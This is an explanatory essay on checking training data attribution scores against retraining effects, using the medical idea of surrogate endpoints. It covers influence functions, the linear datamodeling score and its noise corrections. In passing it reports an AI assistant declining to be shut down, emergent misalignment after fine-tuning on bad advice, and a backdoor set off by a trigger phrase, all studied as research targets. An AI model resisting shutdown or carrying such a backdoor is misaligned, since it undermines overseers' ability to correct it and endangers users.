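# Validating training data attribution by the standards of surrogate endpoints

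## What attribution scores estimate and why retraining cannot check them on the largest models

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for what a machine learning model does. A language model learns its behaviour from a very large collection of documents in pretraining, then from smaller, chosen sets of examples in fine-tuning. An attribution method takes the trained model and one behaviour, and gives each training document an attribution score, which estimates how much that document increases or decreases the behaviour.

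When a model gives people dangerous advice, we may want to know which training documents caused it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The models then gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. All 5,900 examples were bad advice, so reading them does not show which ones caused the harmful answers.

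Attribution scores estimate how a model's behaviour would differ if its developer had trained it without certain documents. The direct way to find out is to make a data intervention, which means removing, adding or reweighting a set of documents, then train again and measure how much the behaviour changes. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, because the starting values and the order of the documents are random, so one repeats the run with several random seeds and averages the results. That average change is the retraining effect. It is called the target effect when the model and the behaviour are the ones that a safety decision is about.

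The effect of removing a document from the training data depends on which other documents remain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dozens of differently worded articles stating that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Removing any one of them will probably leave the model able to state the fact, but removing all of them may not.

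### The influence function

Testing every document by removing it and retraining takes one full training run per document (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). The best-known way to avoid this retraining is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017) brought into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

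The derivation is short. Training adjusts the parameters θ, the numbers inside the model, until the average loss over all N documents is as low as it will go. (The loss L measures how badly the model predicts a document.) At that lowest point the pulls of the individual documents cancel out. Now give one document z a little extra weight ε. The pulls no longer cancel, and a slope of ε∇L(z, θ) remains, where the gradient ∇L lists how the loss on z changes with each parameter. The parameters have to move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss surface curves, which is what the Hessian H records: it is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. A move of Δθ changes the slope by HΔθ, so the new resting point satisfies HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, which gives Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Finally, let f be any number that measures the behaviour. Its gradient ∇f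 turns the shift in parameters into a shift in behaviour, and dividing by ε leaves

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇f is the query gradient, the direction in which moving the parameters strengthens the behaviour. The training gradient ∇L(z, θ), with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on document z moves them. The inverse Hessian in the middle accounts for all the other documents. It gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss on those documents much. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the remaining data. They showed that, in a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the Hessian made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising a given 7, when many of them were harmful.

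A positive value means that extra weight on z raises f. Multiplying the value by −1/N predicts the effect of removing z. Sign conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing their results. Yu and colleagues drop the minus sign to estimate a reduction in loss. In Zhu and Cangelosi's version, f is the loss on a test example, so a positive value marks a harmful document.

A toy case shows how good the approximation can be. Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to ten data points by least squares, so that θ is their mean. The mean is 5, and one of the points is 14. The formula predicts that removing this point will shift the mean by −(14 − 5)/10 = −0.9. The mean actually moves from 50/10 = 5 to 36/9 = 4, a shift of −1. The small error arises because the formula treats removing a whole data point as an infinitesimal change.

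Even choosing f takes some work for a language model. One cannot differentiate the rate of dangerous answers directly, because it depends on sampled text and a judge's verdicts. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had another language model grade them from 0 to 9, subtracted each question's average grade, and weighted each answer's gradient by the result. Their query gradient therefore contrasts harmful with harmless answers to the same question. Without the subtraction, it would also reflect what all the answers have in common, such as being in English.

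The derivation assumes that training reached the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss surface. This holds for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, for which Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. The loss surface of a large neural network is not a single bowl, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. For these networks, practitioners replace H with an approximation that always has an inverse, the Gauss-Newton Hessian plus a small constant known as damping.

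For a while, size was the bigger obstacle. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, nevertheless computed influence at that scale, when the largest models previously treated had 300 million parameters. They handled each layer separately and approximated its part of the Hessian by a product of two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs, with a correction to the scale. This approximation, called EK-FAC, appears throughout the literature. They also reused the training gradients across dozens of queries instead of recomputing them for each one.

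In their results, the most influential passages for one query changed with model size. The query was an answer in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme, and the top passage came from a novel about a spaceship's computer that is reluctant to part from its crew. If the top passages change that much with scale, a successful check on a small model does not validate the scores on a large one.

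Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with how the parameters would respond to a document if they had to stay close to their trained values. They did not retrain the large models to check the scores. They acknowledged that earlier work had found influence functions a poor match to real retraining, and that they had not examined how well this local response captures what training does.

### Other methods and their uses in safety

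Several other families of methods estimate the same thing. Retraining-based methods such as datamodels train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a simple predictor to the results. Trajectory methods such as TracIn add up, over checkpoints saved during training, how closely each document's gradient aligned with the query gradient. Representation methods skip gradients and compare the model's internal activations on a document with its activations when it shows the behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes this comparison using a probe, a direction in activation space that stands for the behaviour. Other methods, used as baselines, only count shared words. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats these as a separate family, on the ground that each source of information brings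 its own assumptions about what influence is.

Computing attribution scores is no longer the hard part. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four GPUs to run several gradient-based methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters, with 512 training sequences in each benchmark run. Goodfire scored a complete fine-tuning dataset of 378,000 examples for about $30 with its probe and about $320 with a gradient-based method.

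Safety researchers want attribution scores mainly for diagnosis. When a model outputs a request not to be shut down, it matters whether it is repeating passages from science fiction or drawing on something more general, and Grosse and colleagues offered influence functions as evidence on that question. A second proposed use is filtering, in which removing the highest-scoring documents and retraining should weaken the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, and Goodfire both report that filtering weakened the behaviour in the fine-tuned models they studied. Scores can also be used to audit a dataset. Goodfire's highest-ranked examples came from preference data, in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected answer, and many appeared to have the labels swapped, with the harmful answer marked as accepted.

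A developer who filters training data using wrong attribution scores discards data needlessly and fails to remove the behaviour, but discovers this when testing the new model. An auditor who clears a dataset based on wrong scores may never learn of the mistake.

### What a direct check costs

Testing attribution scores against measured retraining effects requires many training runs. The usual test, the linear datamodeling score, compares predictions with the results of retraining on many random subsets of the training data. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) treats five seeds per subset as the standard protocol, so 100 subsets require 500 runs. The paper notes that the computation required limits such tests to small models.

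By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs 2 billion tokens, so one run takes 6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, so it would finish the run in about 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. At the $2.50 an hour that Goodfire assumes for such a chip, the run costs about two dollars.

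A reasonable round figure for training a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less, though the largest may have taken more. The table compares the two and adds a fine-tuning run like those of Paulo and colleagues, assuming 300 tokens per example.

| Training run | Operations | H100-hours | Cost of one run | Cost of 500 runs |
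|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.05 | $0.13 | $65 |
| Training a 100-million-parameter model from scratch | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 | $2 | $1,000 |
| Training a frontier model from scratch | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $174 million | $87 billion |

These are rough figures, and a company that owns its chips will pay less than the rental price, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the 500 runs would cost more than two years of its computing spending at that rate. If the true cost were ten times lower, they would still cost most of a quarter's spending. Vary and colleagues found statistical corrections that cut the number of retrainings two- to fivefold in their small-scale experiments, but the same reduction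 here would leave a bill of at least $17 billion. The 500 runs would also take about forty years if done one after another on 100,000 H100s, since each takes about a month.

Developers could conceivably retrain a frontier model once without some documents, since they train new models anyway. But one run cannot separate the effect of removing the documents from random variation due to the seed.

As the first row of the table shows, the obstacle is pretraining, not size as such. If the suspect documents entered in a short, late stage of fine-tuning, a developer can go back to the checkpoint before that stage and repeat it as often as necessary. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filter they tried. The direct check becomes infeasible when the suspect documents are somewhere in the pretraining text, and trust in the scores then has to come from something that takes less compute.

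### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has long faced a similar problem. Doctors treat high blood pressure largely to prevent strokes. A trial must follow thousands of patients for years to show directly that a new drug prevents strokes, because few of them will have one in any given month. Blood pressure responds within weeks and costs almost nothing to measure. Stroke is the true endpoint, the outcome that matters to patients, and blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, a quick or cheap measurement that a trial uses in its place. Regulators accept this surrogate for blood pressure drugs because earlier trials measured both endpoints, and the drugs that lowered blood pressure generally prevented strokes as well.

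In attribution, the data intervention corresponds to the drug and the target effect to the stroke. A setting, meaning one combination of model family, scale, training stage, dataset and behaviour, corresponds to one clinical trial. A proxy, meaning any quantity that is easier to measure and used instead of the target effect, corresponds to the surrogate.

An attribution score fits this scheme less well than it seems to, because it is a forecast rather than a measurement taken after an intervention. Doctors measure blood pressure after the patient has taken the drug, so the reading can reflect the drug's effects on the circulation, including ones its makers never expected. An attribution method computes its score before anyone has changed any data, from a model trained on all the documents, including those under suspicion. Its clinical counterpart would be a doctor's prediction, from the patient's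 chart, of how well the drug will work. An accurate blood pressure reading can still mislead if the drug does harm by some other route, whereas the doctor's prediction can fail simply because the reasoning is bad, even if the drug does nothing surprising.

Two of the checks that need less compute measure a model after an intervention, so they resemble clinical surrogates more closely than the others do. In one, researchers retrain a model without the suspect documents, which is the intervention of interest, but they do it on a small model instead of the large one. In the other, called a tail-patch run, they give the large model itself one extra training step on the documents that a method ranks highest and record how its output changes. This is a different intervention, since training briefly on some documents again at the end is not the same as never having trained on them.

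## Stating the decision and the effect that the score must predict

A document can matter a great deal under one change to the training data and not at all under another. An attribution score is therefore only correct or incorrect relative to a stated change, and validation starts with writing down the target effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, specify an effect by three things: a measure of behaviour, an intervention on the data, and the training process that produces a new model after the intervention. Written out, it is

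effect = E[B(θ′) − B(θ)]

where B measures the behaviour, θ stands for the parameters of the original model, θ′ for the parameters after the intervention and the new training, and E for the average over random variation in training.

Two methods may rank documents differently because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different effects. Li and colleagues separated these explanations using a clothing-image classifier simple enough for them to compute the effects exactly, so approximation error could not cause any disagreement. Ranking the training images by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The effects of one extra training step on each image were almost uncorrelated with the effects of letting the model settle at a new optimum.

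### The choices that define a target effect

Developers rarely remove a single document, and the effects of removing documents individually do not add up to the effect of removing them as a group. For example, the correct score for any one article on Marie Curie's birthplace may be zero, even if removing all such articles would have a large effect. The sum can also be too large. Suppose that a model can give a dangerous recipe only if it has trained on two documents, one listing the ingredients and one giving the procedure. Removing either document eliminates this ability, so adding the two individual effects gives twice the effect of removing both.

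Most methods nevertheless score a group by summing its members' scores. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sum near zero can mean either that no member matters much or that large effects in opposite directions cancel. In its experiments on small image classifiers, the summed estimate tended to be less accurate when the members' scores varied more.

**Removal, addition or reweighting.** A model that could not have learned arithmetic without certain text may still gain nothing from seeing that text again. A developer choosing data to add therefore needs different scores from one choosing data to filter out. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) treats removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture as separate questions, and argues that an estimate for one does not justify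 acting on another. A developer who removes documents must also specify whether to train for fewer steps, repeat the remaining text or bring in new text, because each of these can affect the behaviour too.

A developer can retrain a model from scratch or from the checkpoint before fine-tuning. Returning to the checkpoint keeps everything the model learned in pretraining, including anything that supports the behaviour, while starting from scratch can remove that as well. The standard influence function does not distinguish these cases. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that applying the function to the data of two stages together assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but a model often forgets part of what it learned in the earlier stage. The paper's method, Source, divides training into segments and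 needs only a few saved checkpoints (six in its experiments).

Reinforcement learning makes this choice harder because the model trains on answers it generated itself, so removing an early example also changes the later training data. A developer can measure the example's effect with the later data held fixed, or let the changed model generate new data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) constructs a case in which the same example helps by one of these measures and harms by the other. It also proves that knowing all the fixed-data effects does not, in general, determine the effects when the data change. A developer who will rerun reinforcement learning after filtering needs the effect that includes the change in data.

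Safety decisions usually concern how often a model does something, but many methods score documents by their effect on the loss for one written answer. That loss averages over all the words of the answer, most of which may have nothing to do with the harm. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions with answers and explanations. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that did not match. The researchers measured how well the scores found each kind, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores for the effect on the answer reached 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, while scores for the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for the mismatched explanations. With the simplest gradient method, the explanation loss reached 0.596 and a measure based on the answer reached 0.242.

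The retraining effect is an average over training runs, but a developer releases one model. A behaviour that appears in 1% of answers in every run has the same average rate as one that appears in 10% of answers in one run out of ten and never in the others. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a document by how its removal changes the whole distribution over runs. In a small regression problem, removing the training point with the largest effect on the distribution shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Removing a different point shifted the average most. A score for the average effect would have ranked the first point too low for anyone worried about the worst run.

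### What practical influence functions approximate

In a neural network, the influence function's usual target is neither retraining from scratch nor further training on the reduced dataset. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified what it does approximate and named it the proximal Bregman response function. To remove document z, start at the trained parameters θ₀ and find the parameters θ that minimise

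(1/N) Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θ₀)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where yᵢ(θ) is the model's output on training document i.

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. D, the Bregman divergence, is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared distance between the two outputs. Subtracting the straight line removes any slope at θ₀, so the trained model counts as optimal even if its developer stopped training early. The second term raises the loss on z, which undoes some of what training on z did. The third term penalises moving the parameters away from their trained values, with a strength set by the damping constant λ.

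The earlier toy example, a single number θ fitted to ten points with mean 5, shows how much this can matter. Suppose training started at θ = 0 and stopped at 3, 60% of the way to the mean. Removing the point at 14 lowers the mean to 4.

- Repeating the same training without the point ends 60% of the way to 4, at 2.4. The shift is −0.6.
- Continuing from 3 until training converges ends at 4, a shift of +1. The sign is wrong because the extra training outweighs the removal.
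- The proximal Bregman response is −1.22 without damping and −0.58 with λ = 1.

A developer who filters and retrains will see −0.6. The damped response happens to be close to this value, but someone who chose λ for numerical convenience has no reason to expect that.

Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence estimates and the effect of retraining without one example into five parts. Three reflect a different target, and come from continuing from the trained parameters instead of starting over, from damping, and from unfinished training. The other two are calculation errors, one from treating the response as linear and one from solving the equations approximately. The first three were larger than these errors in every neural network they tried, including a two-layer language model. The table gives their correlations between influence estimates and three measured changes in test loss,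 for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual correlations are rough because the experiments removed only 20 examples, one at a time, and seed noise can hide the small effect of a single example. The difference between the columns is still too large to attribute to chance. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, and they proposed the proximal Bregman response as a new gold standard. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise treats the practical formula as the exact influence for this other quantity.

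The proximal Bregman response works well as a standard for debugging the calculation, since computing it takes only a short extra optimisation. It cannot replace the target effect when a developer intends to retrain. In the first row of the table, the same estimates correlate at 0.98 with the response and at −0.55 with retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores for large language models against this response, and Choi and colleagues used it to test their improved group estimates. These checks test the approximation but don't show that filtering would work. Bae and colleagues found that the approximation also gets worse for large groups, with the straight-line error rising sharply as they removed more of the training data.

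### Attribution decay

For some target effects, the correct score may be close to zero for every document. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a study of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture. They found that any one training image affects a given output less as the training set grows, and they named this attribution decay. *When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026) reports that one can often remove any single image, or every image by a given artist, from a large dataset without appreciably changing the result. In one example, a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists produced almost the same portrait when any one artist was left out.

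Dai and Gifford avoided retraining by building each generator as an ensemble of smaller components, each trained on a different subset of the data. To remove a training image, they switched off the components trained on it and generated the picture again. They then measured the distance between the original picture and the alternative that differed most from it. WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a fuller copy of the MIT release, reports 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The distance shrank as an inverse power of the dataset's size, whether the researchers compared pixels or meaning.

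An ensemble might dampen the influence of single images because each image is used to train only some of its components. The researchers checked this by training 1,282 separate models at small scale, and the decay still appeared. It also persisted when they held the removed fraction of the data constant, so each image's shrinking share of the data does not fully explain it. They did not run the retraining check on the largest datasets, so the result there depends on the ensembles.

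Dai argues that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. That is right about single removals, but removing any one article on Marie Curie's birthplace can also leave the output unchanged, although together the articles teach the model the fact. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a similar example from Dai. A model trained without David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* might still produce something like it, because parodies and glimpses of the painting remain in the data. The study therefore gives no reason to stop looking for a responsible group, but it is a reason not to validate scores by removing one document at a time, since a method could report zero for every document and be nearly correct.

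Whether language models show the same decay probably depends on how much of the training text supports the behaviour. General knowledge and common attitudes appear in many documents, so removing one should seldom matter. Removing a document is more likely to matter when its text is rare. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a small model that could reproduce a whole sequence of Japanese words from a single token, although it was trained on deduplicated English text. Nobody retrained the model without that sequence, but the ability very likely came from seeing it in training.

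Removing a small group of training examples can clearly change a language model's behaviour. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied 177 email addresses that models had memorised after fine-tuning on text with overlapping fragments. Retraining from the previous checkpoint, without the overlapping text in the latest batch of data, left only 10 of the addresses memorised. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar result for planted falsehoods, such as a training example that places the origin of an Italian cheese in Canada. Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each falsehood made the model repeat it less often.

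These tests involved specific facts with few sources. A disposition such as flattering users could have thousands of sources, and the correct scores for single documents would then tend towards zero, as in the image models. Sources are also harder to find when there are many. Yu and colleagues found that repeated facts and distracting documents each made language-model attribution less accurate.

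### Judging scores by their usefulness

Because measuring the retraining effect takes so much compute, some researchers would judge attribution by whether it improves decisions. Matlin and colleagues argue for this approach in pretraining. They think developers should use attribution to identify properties of useful data, then test those properties on new data against selection methods that need less compute, counting the compute used for attribution. If simple quality filters do as well for the same total compute, the attribution was not worth running, however accurate its scores are. Attribution can fail this test, which is a merit, and the test also fits how people already use the scores. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a widely used attribution method, lists finding mislabelled examples among the accepted ways to evaluate such methods, and Bae and colleagues noted in 2022 that this task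 does not require exact predictions of retraining.

Success at one task does not establish causal accuracy. Bae and colleagues (2024) observe that the link between such tasks and predicting the effect of removing training examples is often unclear. For instance, mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, so a method might find them without predicting the effect of removing them.

A method's usefulness can also depend on details that have little to do with its general quality. When Li and colleagues looked for mislabelled images, they tried measuring behaviour by the loss and by the model's raw score for the correct class. An influence function had the better detection result with the loss (0.535, against 0.349 for TracIn), but TracIn did better with the raw score (0.602 against 0.421). Matlin and colleagues accept that a successful change to the data proves neither that the explanation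 behind it was right nor that the policy will work elsewhere.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to when the task is the decision itself. If a developer removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model and measures its behaviour, the effect of retraining is also the measure of how useful the scores are. Li and colleagues did this with a backdoor, a harmful response that a trigger phrase sets off. Removing the top 10% of examples by one of their scores cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. This result validates the scores only for choosing that group. It is little evidence about the low scores, which an auditor would need in order to clear the remaining 90%.

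### A worked specification

Suppose a company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples of health advice and finds that 3% of the model's answers to medication questions are dangerous. The company has computed attribution scores and is considering removing the 1,000 examples that the scores rank as most responsible for the dangerous answers. The thresholds below are illustrative, but a real specification needs an entry in every row.

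| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the filtered model if dangerous answers fall below 1% and accuracy on ordinary medication questions drops by less than one percentage point. Otherwise, rebuild the dataset. |
| Documents | The 1,000 highest-ranked examples, as a group |
| Intervention | Complete removal, with no new text. The remaining examples repeat slightly more often, so the number of training steps stays the same. |
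| Training process | Return to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat the fine-tuning with new random seeds. No reinforcement learning follows. |
| Behaviour | The share of dangerous answers among ten sampled answers to each of 500 new questions, with the same grader throughout |
| Average or worst case | The average over seeds must meet the threshold, and no single run may exceed 2%. |

The target effect is the change in the average rate of dangerous answers, and the company needs that rate to fall by more than two percentage points. The scores must therefore predict the size of the effect. If the company only had to choose between two filters, the scores would only need to rank them correctly. A score in units of loss can't be used to predict the change in the rate until someone has measured how loss relates to the rate.

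In the clinical parallel, a patient is one training run with its own seed. The treatment is removing the 1,000 examples, and control patients are runs trained on all 20,000. The true endpoint is the rate of dangerous answers. The 500 questions are repeated measurements on the same patient, so asking 5,000 would measure each model more precisely but would not show how much the effect varies between runs. The trial is the comparison of filtered and unfiltered runs in this setting. Repeating it with another model family or another harmful behaviour would be a second trial.

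## Measuring the retraining effect precisely enough to test a score against it

Comparing filtered with unfiltered runs would test the health-advice company's scores for only one group of 1,000 examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once, using random subsets of the data.

### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* introduced this test, which requires a set of queries. Each query is an output or behaviour for which the method has scored every training document.

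1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, typically with half the documents in each.
2. Train R models on each subset S, using different seeds, and average their outputs on each query q. Call this average F_q(S).
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the documents in it: G_q(S) = Σ τ_q(i), where τ_q(i) is the score of document i and the sum runs over the documents in S.
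4. For each query, rank the subsets by G_q and by F_q, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation).
5. Average the correlations over all Q queries.

In one line,

LDS = (1/Q) Σ_q corr( rank G_q(S), rank F_q(S) )

where the correlation runs over the M subsets. A value of 1 means that the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. If there are four subsets and the scores get the order right except for swapping the first two, the correlation is 0.8.

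The same retrained models can be used to test every attribution method on every query. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 300 subsets and 40 seeds per subset. They recorded the outputs on 2,000 test images and released the results, so anyone with a new method can test it on this task without retraining any models. Testing scores for a different model or behaviour requires new training runs. The minimum number depends on three sources of error that Vary and colleagues analyse: randomness in retraining, randomness in the attribution method, and the limited number of subsets.

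### Training noise

Suppose the scores are fixed and we measure how well they correlate with the retrained models' outputs. Let σ_F² be the variance of the true average output across subsets, which is the signal, and σ_ε² the variance between runs on the same subset, which is the noise. Averaging over R seeds leaves noise of σ_ε²/R. Because this noise is unrelated to the scores, it does not change their covariance with the outputs. It does increase the variance of the outputs, which appears in the denominator of the correlation. With λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², the result is

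measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. The table shows the effect on a true correlation of 0.50, using the median values of λ that Vary and colleagues estimated on three tasks. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Task and model | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
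|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With the standard five seeds, retraining noise would lower the measured correlation on CIFAR-10 by almost a quarter, and adding more subsets would not correct this. Identical LDS values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI therefore do not mean that the scores are equally good. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer, because for any one query the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor.

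The image classifiers started from random parameters, whereas the two language models started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint. This may partly explain the difference in λ, although the tasks differ in other ways too. If it does, tests of pretraining data will need more seeds than tests of fine-tuning data.

The correction takes the variance between runs on each subset, averages it over subsets, divides by R, and subtracts the result from the variance of the subset averages. The difference estimates the signal variance and replaces the inflated variance in the correlation. On CIFAR-10 with two seeds, for example, a true signal variance of 1 would appear as 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.7. A true correlation of 0.50 would then be measured as 0.30 before the correction and, apart from sampling error, 0.50 after it. The correction requires at least two seeds per subset, because the noise can't be estimated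 from a single run.

Without the correction, a fixed budget of training runs must be split between more seeds, which reduce attenuation, and more subsets, which make the correlation itself more precise. Vary and colleagues prove bounds on the error with and without the correction. If the error follows these bounds, halving it takes eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it. Their two- to fivefold saving comes from a related calculation, which estimates the standard five-seed score from two seeds per subset. This estimate is useful for comparing new results with published ones, but the five-seed score is itself still attenuated.

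Strictly, the formula applies to Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves, while LDS uses ranks. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, (6/π) arcsin(r/2) converts a Pearson correlation r into a rank correlation, so 0.50 becomes 0.48. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and numbers of seeds and models, the average departure from the values this assumption predicts stayed below 0.006. When the signal is very weak, the subtraction can leave a variance estimate that is zero or negative. The published algorithm then returns a correlation of zero, which means the measurement failed and is not evidence against the scores.

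### Noise in the scores

Attribution scores also vary with the seed of the model used to compute them, and some methods add more randomness by compressing gradients with random projections. Averaging the scores from E separately trained models reduces this noise, and the correlation follows the same formula, with E in place of R and a noise ratio c for the scores in place of λ. One can estimate c from the disagreement between two sets of scores, then forecast the LDS of a larger ensemble. Vary and colleagues' forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured values in most cases, though a noisier version of TRAK needed five members on CIFAR-10.

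Correcting for training noise gives a fairer picture of the scores because that noise comes from the measurement, whereas noise in the scores themselves affects anyone who acts on them. If c were 1, scores from a single model with an LDS of 0.40 could reach about 0.57 with a very large ensemble, but only for a developer who could train that ensemble. A frontier developer usually has one fully trained model, so the relevant LDS from a small-scale test is the one for scores computed from a single model, even when the paper's headline figure comes from an ensemble of ten or thirty.

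### Too few subsets

Spearman's correlation is biased in small samples. To correct it, Vary and colleagues use a formula from 1948 that needs one further quantity, Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of subsets that predictions and outputs put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With r for the rank correlation computed from M subsets,

corrected correlation = [(M + 1) r − 3τ] / (M − 2)

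For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, the uncorrected value is too low by about 0.04 with 10 subsets and 0.004 with 100. This bias is small compared with the random error for a single query, but averaging over 2,000 queries shrinks the random error and leaves the bias unchanged. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the bias was the larger error, and removing it made 32 subsets as accurate as 96. With four subsets, the error was only 3.2%, measured against the result from all 300.

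A safety team can't count on such savings, because it often has a single query, such as the rate of dangerous answers. With 100 subsets and one query, a true correlation of 0.50 would produce measurements between about 0.34 and 0.63 in 95% of experiments, even without training noise. The bias correction doesn't reduce this spread. Splitting the behaviour into many questions helps only to the extent that different training documents affect the answers to different questions. An unlucky seed can also shift many answers together, because each training run produces the answers to all the questions.

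### Why tests remove half the data

Tests of scores for individual documents remove half the training data because removing much less would make the effect of retraining harder to distinguish from noise. If the effects of documents are additive, the variance of the output across random subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of documents kept. Keeping 95% instead of half makes this signal variance about five times smaller. On CIFAR-10, this would raise λ from 3.43 to about 18, and a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.23 with five seeds.

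Leaving out one training example at a time is the extreme case. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and under the same assumption the signal variance for single removals is 12,500 times smaller than for random halves, so λ is about 43,000. With five seeds, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.005. The signal would equal the noise only with about 43,000 seeds per image.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Earlier researchers had measured correlations near zero in leave-one-out tests and concluded that influence functions could not predict the effect of removing single examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements, removed single training examples, and compared the retrained models' outputs with predictions. The correlation was close to zero for individual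 runs but approached 0.9 as they averaged over hundreds of seeds. The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every training step and takes a lot of compute for large models. The experiment shows that removing a single example can have an average effect that a good method predicts, but not that methods needing less compute would predict it. It also shows that a near-zero correlation from a few seeds is weak evidence against any method.

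### What averaging and ranking discard

Averaging over seeds recovers the mean effect but discards everything else about how runs differ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest also computing LDS for other changes in the distribution of outcomes, such as the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must shift to turn one distribution into the other. They tried this on the concrete data and on handwritten digits, using 20 subsets that each omitted a random 10% of the examples, with 50 seeds per subset. The subsets that most affected the mean were mostly different from those that most affected the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on one task and 11% on the other, about what chance would produce. Of the methods they tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well. An ordinary LDS therefore does not test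 whether the scores can help with a limit on the worst run, such as the health-advice company's.

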